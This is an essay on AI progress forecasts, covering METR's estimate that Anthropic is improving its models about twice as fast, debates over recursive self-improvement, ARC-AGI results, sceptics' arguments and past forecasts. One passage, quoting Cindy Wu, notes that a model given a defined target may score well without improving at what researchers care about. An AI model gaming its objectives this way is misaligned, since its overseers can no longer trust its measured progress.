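The most detailed outside evidence on whether AI is already speeding up AI research comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks on it with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive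 Self-Improvement* (2026) calls the report "commissioned by Anthropic", but Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment, only free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data.

Using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR found that the company's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that adding recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7, and that someone looking only at public models could still argue that progress had jumped once and then returned to its old rate.

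Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR for that gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. This judgement covers well-specified tasks, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that it may not apply to messier work.

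METR also guesses that AI causes "perhaps ≈80%" of the current acceleration. If the pace is now 1.9 times the old rate and AI supplies 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7 times the old rate. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) get the same figure in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, and it was the main reason they moved their forecasts earlier. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, but thinks other causes probably contributed in late 2025.

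Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic, which had the right to remove any non-public information, redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold details that could help other AI developers go faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted that analysis too.

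Anthropic's public estimate was slightly lower. In August it reported a considerable speed-up from AI, though less than a doubling. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the same document put the central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a 1.97-fold speed-up from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

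### A rival explanation

The acceleration may have less to do with AI doing research than METR thinks. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread on LessWrong, compares Anthropic with OpenAI. In 2024, the rate of progress on Epoch AI's index roughly doubled. Epoch finds that this coincided with the first reasoning models, which companies train by large-scale reinforcement learning. The speedup came almost entirely from OpenAI, whose models took the lead. Nobody attributed it to AI doing the research, because AI agents weren't good enough at the time.

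Anthropic's models show no such change in 2024. Their pace roughly doubled in late 2025, so nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic benefited from reinforcement learning a year later. If both changes had sped up the whole field, it would now be moving four times as fast as before 2024, and it isn't. That delay would also help explain why METR's figure falls to 1.4 when it includes all developers, since the period before October 2025 would then include OpenAI's faster progress.

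METR partly agrees, since it also thinks that causes other than AI contributed to the fast progress in late 2025. The disagreement is about why progress is still fast a year later. METR credits AI, but its reasons are redacted, and the published scores fit both explanations.

### Google and OpenAI

Other companies' results look less striking than Anthropic's. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) says that Google DeepMind's results on research automation look more like OpenAI's than like METR's picture of Anthropic. Tadepalli also sees Google's recent success as evidence against a strong loop. Google's newest Gemini models have closed much of the gap with OpenAI's and Anthropic's public models. Six months earlier, Google appeared to be well behind, and people assumed that its rivals' better internal models would keep them ahead. If AI's help with research were already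 deciding the race, Google should have fallen further behind. This evidence is indirect, because Google also has enormous computing resources and nobody outside the companies can compare their unreleased models.

Some figures for how much work AI does are more dramatic. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents do the equivalent of more than three days of research for each day its staff researchers work. Anthropic said in September that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

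Such figures measure how much work AI does but not how important that work is. METR (2026) gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard. Building it without AI would have taken far longer, so the time saved looks huge. But the researcher might never have built it without AI, because it isn't important to the project.

### How much faster are the researchers?

Doubling the pace of progress would take much more than doubling each researcher's speed. Cotra explains why in three steps, and Todd's figures for training compute and algorithms help illustrate the first.

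1. AI researchers speed up only part of the progress. On Todd's figures, training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve threefold, which makes 12-fold growth in effective compute. Twice that pace would be 12² = 144-fold. Training compute still supplies a factor of 4, so algorithms must supply 36 instead of 3, which means improving about 3.3 times as fast. Cotra's own assumptions give 2.5 to 3 times, or 2 to 3 after allowing for uncertainty about METR's result.
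2. Labour is only one input to better algorithms. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour. Improving algorithms two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times as much labour.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months of it, researchers need still more help to keep going at the same pace, perhaps ten times as much as they would have without AI.

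This is as if every researcher had ten working days for each day that passed for everyone else. Cotra stresses that it is different from giving each researcher nine assistants, because ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses the same idea, which it calls "serial labor acceleration".

Informal polls at Anthropic fit Cotra's estimate. Staff used emoji reactions on Slack to say how much the latest model sped up their work, and by October 2026 the reported speed-up had reached a factor of 12. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

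Tadepalli finds these numbers implausible, even with a speed-up of 7 times instead of 12. In the formula with exponents of 0.55 and 0.45, losing a sevenfold speed-up would slow progress as much as cutting experimental compute by a factor of 7^(0.55/0.45) ≈ 10.8. Anthropic should therefore prefer to lose 91% of its experimental compute than lose its best AI models. If progress rises with the square root of the number of researchers, a sevenfold speed-up is worth 7² = 49 times as many people, so Anthropic should also prefer to dismiss 98% of its researchers than lose the models. Tadepalli doubts that Anthropic's researchers would agree with either statement.

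OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question. Tadepalli reports that the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute, or 40% of its staff, to use the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2. Reversing the calculation gives a speed-up of (1/0.7)^(0.45/0.55) ≈ 1.34 for the cut in compute and √(1/0.6) ≈ 1.29 for the cut in staff. Both are far below 7 or 12.

Questions about trade-offs are probably more reliable than questions about speed, because people have to think about what they would lose. But this question compares current AI with GPT-5.2, which was already in use in January 2026, so it leaves out whatever older models contributed. It is also about a different company from the one METR studied.

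There are other reasons to distrust self-reports. Tadepalli wrote a review of METR's report in eight hours with AI and thinks it would have taken a full working week without it, but says this fivefold speed-up applied only to one burst of work. In a trial in early 2025, developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they used AI. By February 2026, METR (2026) thought AI was probably speeding developers up more than in early 2025, but its newer data were too weak to show by how much. METR (2026) also criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff because its sample was small, its wording was poor and people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such questions.

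Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate the speed-up from code output instead of a survey. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per person per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumed that each line was as good as before, allowed for coding being only part of research, and found that every standard economic model implied a more than twofold speed-up from coding agents alone. Others at METR disagree, and Anthropic itself calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

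| Evidence | How many times faster AI makes a researcher |
|---|---|
| Polls of Anthropic staff, October 2026 | up to 12 |
| Cotra's inference from METR's estimate | about 10 |
| Kwa's inference from the amount of code, spring 2026 | more than 2 |
| Tadepalli's conversion of OpenAI's survey | about 1.3, compared with GPT-5.2 |

### Did more computing power do part of the work?

Tadepalli calculates that making each researcher 1.3 times as fast would make overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast. Most of the acceleration would then need another explanation, and Tadepalli suggests experimental compute. METR ruled out training compute as a major cause, but not experimental compute. If Anthropic's experimental compute has grown at twice its usual rate, that alone would make progress 1.24 times as fast.

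Tadepalli has no figures for Anthropic's experimental compute, but argues that it must have grown unusually fast, because a company whose researchers suddenly have many more ideas to test has every reason to buy them more computers. On this view, AI's share of the acceleration falls from METR's 80% to below 50%.

The argument is convincing but incomplete. Multiplying 1.24 by 1.12 gives only about 1.4, which happens to match METR's figure for all developers but is well below the 1.9 for Anthropic. Tadepalli also expects the true speed-up from AI to be somewhat higher than the survey implies.

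AI might be partly responsible even for the extra computers, if Anthropic bought them because AI had made its researchers more productive. Even so, the more of the recent acceleration came from compute, the sooner it will fade. A company can copy AI researchers at will, but it can't keep doubling its experimental compute if chips and power run short.

### Is the loop strong enough to run away?

Even a large speed-up doesn't mean that progress will keep accelerating. Ramez Naam's case against an explosion, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), depends on that distinction. He accepts that AI is helping to improve itself and expects very fast progress by the standards of other technologies, but he argues that, on the best current data, the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. As a rough illustration using the equation, if *b* is 1, a loop five times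 too weak has *c* = 0.2, and each doubling of *A* takes 2^0.8 ≈ 1.7 times as long as the last, even with AI doing all the research.

Naam gives several reasons for this. Ideas get harder to find, so keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources. Even when AI does an impressive amount of work, the gains in actual progress are much smaller. Better AI may therefore be needed just to prevent a slowdown. Nathan Lambert reached a similar view in March. His *Lossy self-improvement* (2026) argues that self-improvement is real but won't lead to a sudden take-off.

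Naam saw no sign of runaway acceleration when he wrote in September. METR's estimate, which came out six weeks later, is evidence against him on that point, at least for one company. But it doesn't show that the loop is strong. In the earlier example with *c* = 0.6, the loop was too weak to sustain itself, yet a tenfold increase in research effort still sped up progress temporarily. One year of fast progress could be the start of an explosion or of a similar temporary surge.

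The gap Naam found between benchmark trends and real work inside OpenAI and Google also supports his case. Even when he compared the same models, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's own figures and 41 times longer than Google's. He also found that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than those extrapolations implied. If AI is less useful in everyday research than benchmarks suggest, gains on benchmarks will add less to the next round of research. Naam admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

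Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, splits the loop into three stages. In the first, better AI supplies more research labour. Davidson thinks this stage is much stronger than it seemed before METR's report, because a moderate rise in capability brought a large rise in labour. In the second, more labour adds to total research effort. Progress has roughly doubled without running into a shortage of compute, though a shortage could still appear later. Davidson takes this to rule out the view that extra labour is almost useless without extra compute. In the third, more effort produces better AI, and here the evidence has changed only a little.

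The conclusion about the second stage assumes that experimental compute didn't also grow faster. If Tadepalli is right that it did, Anthropic never tested what happens when only labour increases. Overall, Davidson thinks an explosion has become more likely but "could go either way".

### Can AI do the research that matters?

Another doubt is whether AI can do all of AI research or only the parts that a program can score. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues that much of AI research is checkable and gives several measures that don't depend on taste. Researchers can test how well a model predicts text it has never seen, which is what developers train it to do. They can measure how quickly it masters a new video game, or count the open mathematical problems it solves. They could even train a model only on text from before 1700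 and see whether it works out general relativity.

Patel concedes that current AI is worse than people at almost everything, and jokes that a system able to solve famous mathematical problems still can't edit his videos. But he thinks that narrow skill at AI research would lead to broad improvements, because better learning methods tend to work in many fields. Researchers invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, to improve machine translation, but it also worked for writing and images. Developers first tried reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programs. Patel expects AI researchers to make as much progress in a single year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

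Cindy Wu objected that choosing a good measure is most of the work. Once researchers define a target, a model may find ways to score well without getting better at what they care about. Someone also has to produce the data it learns from. Patel answers the point about data with a study he paid for, which compared public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress than better designs did. The datasets improved mainly because machine-learning researchers found better ways to filter text and generate it artificially, and neither requires an expert in law or medicine. So if AI can learn to do machine-learning research, it could also improve its own data.

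This answer works well for the first round of training on general text, but less well for choosing what to measure. In METR's and Epoch's trials, models did badly at designing useful tests and experiments. They may soon improve, but people are still better at this part of AI research.

Patel's argument also concerns how much of the research AI can take over. It doesn't resolve the problems Naam and Tadepalli raise, which are that ideas may become too hard to find and that there may not be enough compute to test them. Even in a fully automated laboratory, the tenth doubling could still take 12 years, as in the earlier example.

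AI could speed up its own improvement enough to affect what happens by 2030 even if the speed-up didn't keep growing. Davidson expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times as fast even without continued acceleration. If spending on training stopped growing, scores would rise at about 56% of the earlier pace, and a speed-up of 1/0.56 ≈ 1.8 times would offset this. METR's guess implies that AI has already sped up Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times. But the company would have to sustain that speed-up as ideas got harder to find, and it would probably be short of compute for experiments too.

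## What else do sceptics say stands in the way of a fast path?

AI progress could slow because ideas get harder to find or because companies run short of computing power for experiments. Other sceptics describe obstacles that more computing power might not remove. AI may lack abilities that nearly everyone has, it may master AI research without getting much better at medicine or management, and companies may take decades to use it fully. Some people also doubt any prediction of sudden transformation because such transformations are rare.

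### What models may be missing

Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, but for much of the past year and a half he argued that AI models lack a basic ability to learn. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), he imagined a saxophone teacher who sends each student away after one failed attempt and gives the next student written notes on what went wrong. Nobody would master the saxophone that way, but that is roughly how people have to teach a language model a job. The model's network stays the same from one conversation to the next, so it can follow written instructions but doesn't improve with practice as a new employee does.

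Patel still says this weakness makes models less productive, but he has become more optimistic because he now expects AI that is good at AI research to produce more generally capable successors.

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who led AI research at Meta for years, argues that models trained mainly on text don't understand the physical world. In talks he has compared them with a four-year-old, who has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the eyes send the brain 2 million bytes a second, the child has taken in 16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 10¹⁴ bytes, about as much as all the text used to train a large language model. The comparison is rough, because what a child sees usually changes little from one moment to the next. But the models' poor results on simple visual puzzles fit LeCun's view. His argument matters most for robots, and less for AI that exceeds people only at computer work.

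The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind* that neural networks need explicit symbols, like those of algebra, to apply a rule reliably to unfamiliar cases. Morning Coffee's *Will AIs Exceed Human Intelligence?* (2026), a blog post that disagrees with him, lists problems that Marcus thinks larger models alone won't fix, including invented facts, faulty reasoning and poor handling of unusual cases.

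Models have become less likely to invent facts. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it should have admitted that it didn't know. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra did so 51% of the time, down from 92% for the previous model. That is a large improvement, but the rate would still be unacceptable in an employee.

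Sceptics also say that models are unreliable and poor at judging what matters, and *Humanity's First Exam* and Epoch's trial confirmed these weaknesses. But they may be gone in a year. The best record of how long such weaknesses last is ARC-AGI, a series of tests built around abilities that models lacked.

### Three versions of ARC-AGI

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created ARC-AGI in 2019, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, not how many it already has. By this definition, a program that needs millions of games to become good at chess is less intelligent than a person who needs a few thousand.

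In Version 1, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, each a "before" and an "after", and has to apply the same rule to a new grid. Every task has a different rule, so memorising old answers doesn't help. Version 2 has the same format, but each task combines several rules. Version 3 is a set of simple games with no instructions. The player has to explore, work out how the game behaves, guess what counts as winning and then plan how to win. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) gives the early results, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the latest ones.

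| Version | Typical time for a person | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2019) | 30 seconds a task | about 20% (2020) | 53.5% (2024) |
| 2 (March 2025) | 5 minutes a task | 24% (2025) | 91% (2026) |
| 3 (March 2026) | 8 minutes a game | 0.5% (March 2026) | 81% on the standard setup, 100% on an adapted one (late 2026) |

The scores for versions 1 and 2 are the winning scores in the foundation's competitions and an earlier one on the website Kaggle. The scores for version 3 are the best by frontier models.

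Scores on version 3 depend on how many moves a player takes. If the human standard for a level is *h* moves and the model takes *a*, it scores

(*h*/*a*)²

on that level, with a cap on the bonus for beating the human standard. A model that takes twice as many moves gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels also count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15.

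A model that finished only the easy first level of every game, in four times the standard number of moves, would score (1/4)² × 1/15 ≈ 0.4%. The early score of 0.5% therefore doesn't mean that the best model won one game in 200.

The foundation kept a game if at least two of the ten members of the public who tried it finished, so its claim that people can solve 100% of the games doesn't mean that every person can. The standard *h* comes from a middling performer among those who completed the level, so a model that scores 100% is better than many of the people tested, but not necessarily better than the best of them. Similarly, panels of people solved every task in version 2, but the average person got 60%, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026).

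### How much of the gap was memory?

GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on version 3 under the standard setup. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% in September, and GPT-6.2 Astra reached 70.3% in November. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2%.

GPT-6 Astra had already scored 99.9% on the adapted setup in September, and GPT-6.2 Astra then became the first model to reach 100%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. On the standard setup, a model can carry forward only the notes it selects. The adapted setup also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories to fit.

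In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described the effect of these settings on GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no frontier model had got past the first level on the official setup. With the settings on, Sol finished all six levels.

The adapted setup is arguably the fairer comparison with people, who remember what they were thinking a minute ago. Its settings also work for any long task, not just these games. ARC Prize prefers the standard setup because it treats every company's models alike, which is a good reason when comparing models with each other. The 30-point difference between GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores suggests that its lower score was partly due to a lack of memory rather than a lack of ability.

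Software written for particular games deserves less credit. In a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% when it used a program by researchers at Duke University, but in another game its score stayed at 0% with the same program. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that such programs mostly reflect the intelligence of the people who wrote them.

GPT-6 Astra took fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. It wrote down each game's rules in a compact shorthand and used them to plan. But the run on the adapted setup cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 a game. The foundation paid its human testers at most about $21 a game, so the model had reached human level at this task but still cost far more than a person.

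### Did the tests fail, or only the dates?

A model that scores 0.5% on games that members of the public can finish clearly lacks something, but that doesn't mean the gap will remain in five years.

Version 1 identified a real gap. Developers trained far larger models between 2019 and 2024, but these still did badly on it. Even the newest models in March 2026 did poorly if they answered without reasoning first. Scores rose with OpenAI's o1 and o3, which worked through problems step by step. Chollet was therefore right that making the same kind of model larger wouldn't be enough, but the missing part could be added to language models without replacing them.

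*Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) makes a similar claim about version 3. Marcus had campaigned for nearly a decade for AI that builds symbolic models of the world, and found it "extraordinarily vindicating" that Astra did so. He accepts that Astra seems to be a real advance. But outsiders know too little about how it works to tell whether OpenAI designed this ability or it emerged from ordinary training. If it emerged from training, Marcus was right that AI needed such models but wrong to doubt that neural networks could learn to build them.

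The sceptics' predictions about timing have held up less well than their diagnosis. Version 1 of the test lasted about five years, and version 2 lasted less than two before four teams passed 85% in the 2026 competition. Version 3 lasted about six months on the adapted setup. According to Pixel Magazine, Chollet said that progress had been twice as fast as he predicted. One reason is that far more people are now trying to beat the tests. The 2026 competitions drew 8,466 teams, compared with 913 in 2020.

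High scores may also exaggerate what models have learned. The foundation believes that developers trained models on large numbers of puzzles like those in versions 1 and 2, whether deliberately or not. For example, Gemini 3 referred to colours by ARC's own code numbers, although the prompt hadn't mentioned them. Version 3 makes this harder because its private games were designed to differ from the public ones. But a developer could still train a model on many invented games of the same general kind, and nobody outside the companies knows whether any has done so.

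*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) shows how quickly such abilities can spread. It describes a system that uses an open model, runs offline on a single graphics processor and scored 76% on version 3's public leaderboard in nine hours. Its developers built it for the test, so its score is weaker evidence of general ability than a frontier model's. But it had no training on the test games and learned each one by recording confirmed rules and failed guesses in its own files. Learning from notes works quite well for a short game, though Patel thought it a hopeless way to learn the saxophone.

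That doesn't answer Patel's point about jobs. Testers had about 20 minutes for each game, whereas an employee may take six months to learn what a difficult client wants. The games are also abstract and wait for the player to move, so they don't test LeCun's claim about the physical world. Marcus still expects many problems with open-ended work, because nobody knows how robust Astra's new ability is. He points to ten tasks that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage bet on in 2024. As far as Marcus knew in September, no AI had succeeded at any of them.

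The foundation is working on version 4, which will test whether AI can invent new ideas. A sceptic who writes a new test whenever models pass the old one can never be proved wrong. The foundation avoids this by admitting that it is looking for the remaining gap, which it calls a moving target. If it can no longer write tests that are easy for people and hard for AI, that will be strong evidence that the gap has closed.

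So the tests were mostly sound, but people were wrong to assume that a real gap would take a long time to close. Models may still be unable to learn a job in 2030, but their inability to do it now is weak evidence for that.

### From AI research to everything else

A player of ARC-AGI-3 finds out within minutes whether it has finished a level, but a hospital may need five years to find out whether a treatment worked. A company may never find out whether a different chief executive would have done better.

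*ARC-AGI-3* argues that today's reasoning models can automate any field that meets two conditions. The model must already contain enough knowledge of the subject, and it must get exact feedback on whether its answers are correct. Programming and mathematics meet both conditions. Elsewhere, somebody has to collect the knowledge and find a way to check the work, which costs money. The paper therefore predicts that automation will reach the most profitable suitable fields first.

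This matters most for what happens after AI takes over AI research. A company with a superhuman AI researcher would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Top-expert-dominating AI matches or exceeds the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Project's forecasting model treats the move from the first to the second as just another milestone in AI research.

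Tadepalli points out that people who expect slow progress usually reject this assumption. They think AI would need data from medicine, law and other fields, which it couldn't get just by doing AI research faster. METR's study of Anthropic covers only the automation of AI research, so it gives these people no reason to change their minds. Tadepalli finds their argument plausible but hasn't examined it enough to take a firm position.

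Slow feedback could delay progress. Suppose an AI system improves its choice of treatments in ten rounds, each based on the results of the round before. If every treatment takes five years to show its full effect, the ten rounds take 50 years, no matter how fast the AI is.

Doctors don't always have to wait that long. A shrinking tumour can be an early sign that a patient will live longer, though such signs sometimes mislead. Hospitals also have records of millions of past patients, but those records show only what happened after the treatment a doctor chose. If doctors nearly always operated on a certain condition, their records can't show how many patients would have recovered without surgery.

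But human experts learn from the same slow feedback within one career, so the delay depends largely on how much a model can learn from each case. GPT-6 Astra's results on unfamiliar games suggest that models can now learn some things from as little experience as people need. If developers also found a way to combine what copies of a model learn, 10,000 copies could gain 10,000 years of experience in one year.

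Evidence that skills spread between fields is mixed. Patel argues that better learning methods tend to work in many subjects, and Microsoft's diagnostic system improved when general models did. But GPT-6 Astra scored eight times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well models learn new games, while both scored 61 on Artificial Analysis' overall index. On GDPval-AA, a test of professional work, Astra's Elo rating was about 80 points lower, which means Sol should win about 61% of comparisons between them. One release doesn't establish a trend, but it shows that a model can get much better at one kind of task while getting slightly worse at another.

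Whether AI's skills spread beyond programming matters a great deal, because most work isn't like programming. Patel says that information technology makes up about 1% of the economy and that well-specified coding tasks are a small fraction of that. If the skills didn't spread, AI could be superhuman at programming and still leave most work to people.

The gains seem likely to spread at least somewhat, since models have already improved at diagnosis, short fiction and persuasion. A delay of several years in fields with slow feedback is much more plausible than no spread at all. Even if companies fully automated AI research in 2028, such a delay could postpone top-expert-dominating AI until after 2030.

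### Slow adoption and slow progress

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish between inventing better AI methods, turning them into useful products, and getting people and organisations to adopt those products. Adoption is often slowest, because it requires new habits, training and rules. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their buildings and working methods to suit them, which took about forty years.

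Many people use AI at work, but most of them don't use it every day. In the third quarter of 2026, 53% of American employees used it at work at least a few times a year and 16% used it daily, according to Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026). Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports Census Bureau figures showing that a quarter of American businesses use AI, including more than 60% of those in computing and publishing. Use is rising gradually, but in McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies reporting some effect on operating profit hadn't grown from 37%.

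Even heavy users may gain less than they expect. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) summarises a study, reported by Ars Technica, which found that coding agents produced more code but not more finished software. People still had to review the code, which took up the time the agents saved.

A formula known as Amdahl's law shows how this happens. If AI makes a share *p* of a job *s* times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job becomes

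1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times as fast. Suppose that writing code is 30% of the work of releasing a program. If AI makes that part ten times as fast, the whole job becomes only 1.37 times as fast. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, the figure would be 1.43. Any extra time spent on review would reduce the gain further.

Chollet applied similar reasoning to intelligence in a 2017 essay, which AI Myths' *Superintelligence is coming soon* quotes at length. He compared building a cleverer brain to speeding up the conveyor belt in a factory, which doesn't help if the rest of the line can't keep up. He also observed that people with exceptionally high IQs don't achieve proportionally more or solve major outstanding problems. AI has since helped solve several such problems in mathematics, where a proof doesn't depend on customers, regulators or clinical trials. His argument is stronger in fields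 where thinking is only a small part of the work.

Morning Coffee objects that limits on how useful AI is don't show that it can't become more intelligent. The same objection applies to the adoption figures. An AI company can use its own models long before a hospital does, so AI could surpass the best experts at most mental work while the typical business still used it only to draft emails.

Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI wouldn't do much better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. AI has since beaten professional canvassers at raising donations, which counts somewhat against the second prediction. But the donors were giving away part of a £1 bonus, which is a very mild case of acting against their own interests.

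AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that the main disagreement is about self-improvement. It predicts that self-improvement will begin within two to ten years and produce models so capable that earlier estimates of what AI can't do will no longer matter. This reply depends on the case for a self-sustaining loop, which is still uncertain. But more capable AI could well spread faster than electric motors did. Factory owners had to rebuild their factories to use motors well, whereas AI that could do everything a remote employee does could start work with an email account and a list of tasks.

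Slow adoption could also slow AI's progress, because companies need customers' money to pay for larger training runs. In October, AI Forecast Ledger noted a report that OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion below earlier projections, although Anthropic's had been growing about tenfold a year. Adoption also affects how soon AI can learn from experience. If models need years of practice in hospitals to match the best doctors, that practice can't begin until hospitals use them.

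### How much should rarity count?

The philosopher Dan Williams starts his case for "responsible" scepticism with prior probability, which is how likely a claim seems before considering the specific evidence for it. The people he disagrees with expect the largest and fastest transformation in human history within a few years. Such events are extremely rare, so he thinks the claim needs exceptionally strong evidence.

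Bayes' rule shows how much the starting point matters:

new odds = prior odds × how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true.

Two people can agree completely about the evidence and still reach very different conclusions if they started with different probabilities. Suppose the evidence is 20 times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. Someone who started at 1% (odds of 1 to 99) should move to odds of 20 to 99, or about 17%. Someone who started at 10% (odds of 1 to 9) should move to odds of 20 to 9, or about 69%.

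People can reasonably choose very different starting points. There have been perhaps two comparable transformations of the economy in the last 10,000 years, the spread of farming and the Industrial Revolution. At that rate, the chance of one beginning in any four-year period is about 0.08%. But someone could also start from the history of AI research, which got its name from a workshop in 1956. A rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace says that if something hasn't happened in *n* years, the chance that it will happen in the next *m* is

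*m* / (*n* + *m* + 1).

After 70 years of research, with four years left until 2030, this gives 4/75, or about 5%. The rule ignores everything except the number of years, so the result is not a forecast. But it is more than sixty times the other figure. Rarity is therefore a much stronger reason to doubt a sudden transformation of the economy than to doubt that AI will pass the best experts.

People who expect a fast path can also mistakenly count the same evidence more than once. Suppose someone starts by giving a fast path a 5% chance, and thinks that rising exam scores, longer time horizons and new mathematical proofs each multiply the odds by 5. If the three were independent, the odds would rise 125-fold and the probability to about 87%. But the same few models produced all three, so they partly reflect the same skill at checkable tasks. If they reflected nothing else, the odds would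 rise only fivefold and the probability to about 21%.

None of these arguments gives much reason to think that AI will stop short of human level for good. A missing ability may delay progress, slow feedback may make it uneven, and slow adoption may postpone its effects. This supports Williams' view that the best sceptical arguments concern speed and scale more than direction. He still thinks collective decisions should give heavy weight to the possibility that the people he disagrees with are right. The direction matters even if the sceptics are right about the speed. If AI passed the best experts at nearly all mental work in 2045 instead of 2030, children starting school today would still be in their twenties.

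## How have past forecasts fared, and what do forecasters expect now?

For more than sixty years, people have been predicting when machines will match human intelligence, and most of the early dates have passed without it happening. In recent years, forecasters have more often made the opposite mistake, expecting AI to need decades for things it did in a year or two.

### Dates that came too early

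In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted another founder, Marvin Minsky, as expecting a machine with an average person's general intelligence in three to eight years, though he later said the magazine had misquoted him. I. J. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. In 1996 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who now warns about the dangers of AI, expected the intelligence explosion by 2021. Chalmers notes that this date came from extrapolating the growth of computer hardware, an argument Yudkowsky has since dropped.

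Some old predictions could still come true. In 1993 the novelist Vernor Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and in 2005 the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected human-level AI by 2030. Kurzweil based his date on when people would be able to emulate a whole human brain. Nobody is close to doing that, so if his date turns out to be right, it will be for a different reason.

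Chalmers was more cautious, saying in 2010 that he would be "surprised" by human-level AI within three decades because nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. He only meant AI as intelligent as an average person. With fourteen years left, AI already does better than the average person at exams, programming and mathematics, but worse at many simple visual tasks and at learning a job. Chalmers could still be right, but that looks much less likely than it did. He also thought hardware growth was a poor guide to AI progress, whereas on Todd's figures extra computing power has contributed more to recent progress than better algorithms have.

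Predictions still come too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks eleven prominent predictions and had graded five by September. Only one, an olympiad gold medal by 2025, had come true. The misses included Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021 and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site picks the "loudest" predictions, so they aren't a fair sample. It also marks a prediction as missed whether it comes true six months late or never.

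### Forecasts that were too slow

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 people. Some were experts in the subjects of the questions, and others were superforecasters, who have outstanding records at predicting world events. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares their answers with what happened on the first 38 of 172 questions.

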